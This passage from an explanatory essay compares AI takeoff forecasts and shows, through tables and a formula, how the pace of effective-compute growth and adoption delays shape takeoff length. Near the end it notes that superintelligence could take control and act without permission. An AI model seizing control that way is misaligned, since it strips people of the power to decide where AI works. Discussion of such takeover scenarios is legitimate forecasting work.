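The AI 2027 forecast requires only that gradual progress become fast enough, while Yudkowsky's requires a sudden leap at some threshold. A steady rise in research speed would therefore support the AI 2027 forecast more than Yudkowsky's. It would be little evidence for or against Byrnes's forecast, which depends on a new kind of AI.

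### How much the pace matters

A simple example, not a forecast, shows how strongly the length of takeoff depends on what happens to the pace of growth in effective compute. The old pace is tenfold per year, and the last two columns start from it.

| Gap in effective compute | Old pace throughout | Twice the old pace | Pace doubles every six months | Pace halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
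| 100 times | 2 years | 1 year | 11½ months | 3.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 18 months | 14 months | Never |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 years | 3 years | 19 months | Never |

For the accelerating case, let G be the number of factors of ten in the gap. The time in years is

T = ln(1 + G × ln 4) ÷ ln 4

For a gap of 1,000 times, G is 3 and T is about 1.18 years, or 14 months. If the pace instead halves every two years, effective compute grows at most about 770-fold, so AI never crosses the gap.

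With a steady pace, a millionfold gap takes three times as long to cross as a hundredfold gap. If the pace doubles every six months, it takes about 1.7 times as long. People who expect strong acceleration can therefore disagree widely about the size of the gap and still agree that takeoff will be fast. If the pace falls, a large enough gap can prevent takeoff from ever finishing.

### Which slow scenarios survive fast progress?

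Christiano's gradual takeoff would not happen if AI improved much faster than companies could adopt it. Suppose superintelligence requires a thousand times the effective compute of early general AI. The table shows how advanced the systems in wide use would be when superintelligence arrived, measured by their effective compute relative to early general AI.

| Pace | Length of takeoff | Adoption takes one year | Adoption takes one month |
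|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 3 years | 100 times | 830 times |
| Twice the old pace | 18 months | 10 times | 680 times |
| Doubles every six months | 14 months | 1.6 times | 390 times |

In the accelerating case with a one-year delay, most companies would still be using something close to the first early general AI when superintelligence arrived. Weaker systems would have existed at every stage, but few would have had time to change the economy. With a one-month delay, companies would be using much more advanced systems, but 14 months might still be too short for those systems to build many factories or houses.

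Scenarios that rest on slow learning or scarce inputs would also fail. Hanson expects AI to need a vast amount of specific knowledge, Lambert expects growing friction, and Erdil expects full automation to take many years. All three predict that AI will not improve this fast. The argument for an early start also fails if better algorithms cause the acceleration, because starting early was meant to avoid sudden growth in the supply of chips.

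Restraint can keep takeoff slow even when much faster progress is possible. If an agreement halved the pace at every stage, a 14-month takeoff would last 28 months. Such an agreement would be hard to reach. The AI 2027 team tried to write an ending in which developers slowed down for long enough to be confident that their AI was safe, but they could not find a realistic path to the international politics it required. In the ending they published, a company slows down for only a few months and succeeds partly through luck.

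Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change could also be right even if AI's abilities improve rapidly. If hospitals need ten years to change how they work, they may need nearly that long even if the AI they are offered is superintelligent rather than expert-level. But Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence itself would be wrong. Slow adoption also wouldn't give people much time to prepare for superintelligence, because AI companies could develop it with systems that hardly anyone else was using.

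Davidson adds that superintelligence might shorten the delays. It could help companies reorganise and regulators check evidence, or it could take control and act without permission. Slow adoption therefore depends on people continuing to decide where AI may work.

Davidson also doubts that takeoff could last several decades if weaker AI is enormously valuable. If such AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would invest far more and AI would speed up research. He would then expect human-level AI within about ten years, unless it is extremely hard to build. A longer takeoff would require a very wide gap between weaker and human-level AI, a lasting decision to hold back, or AI that earns much less than its supporters expect.
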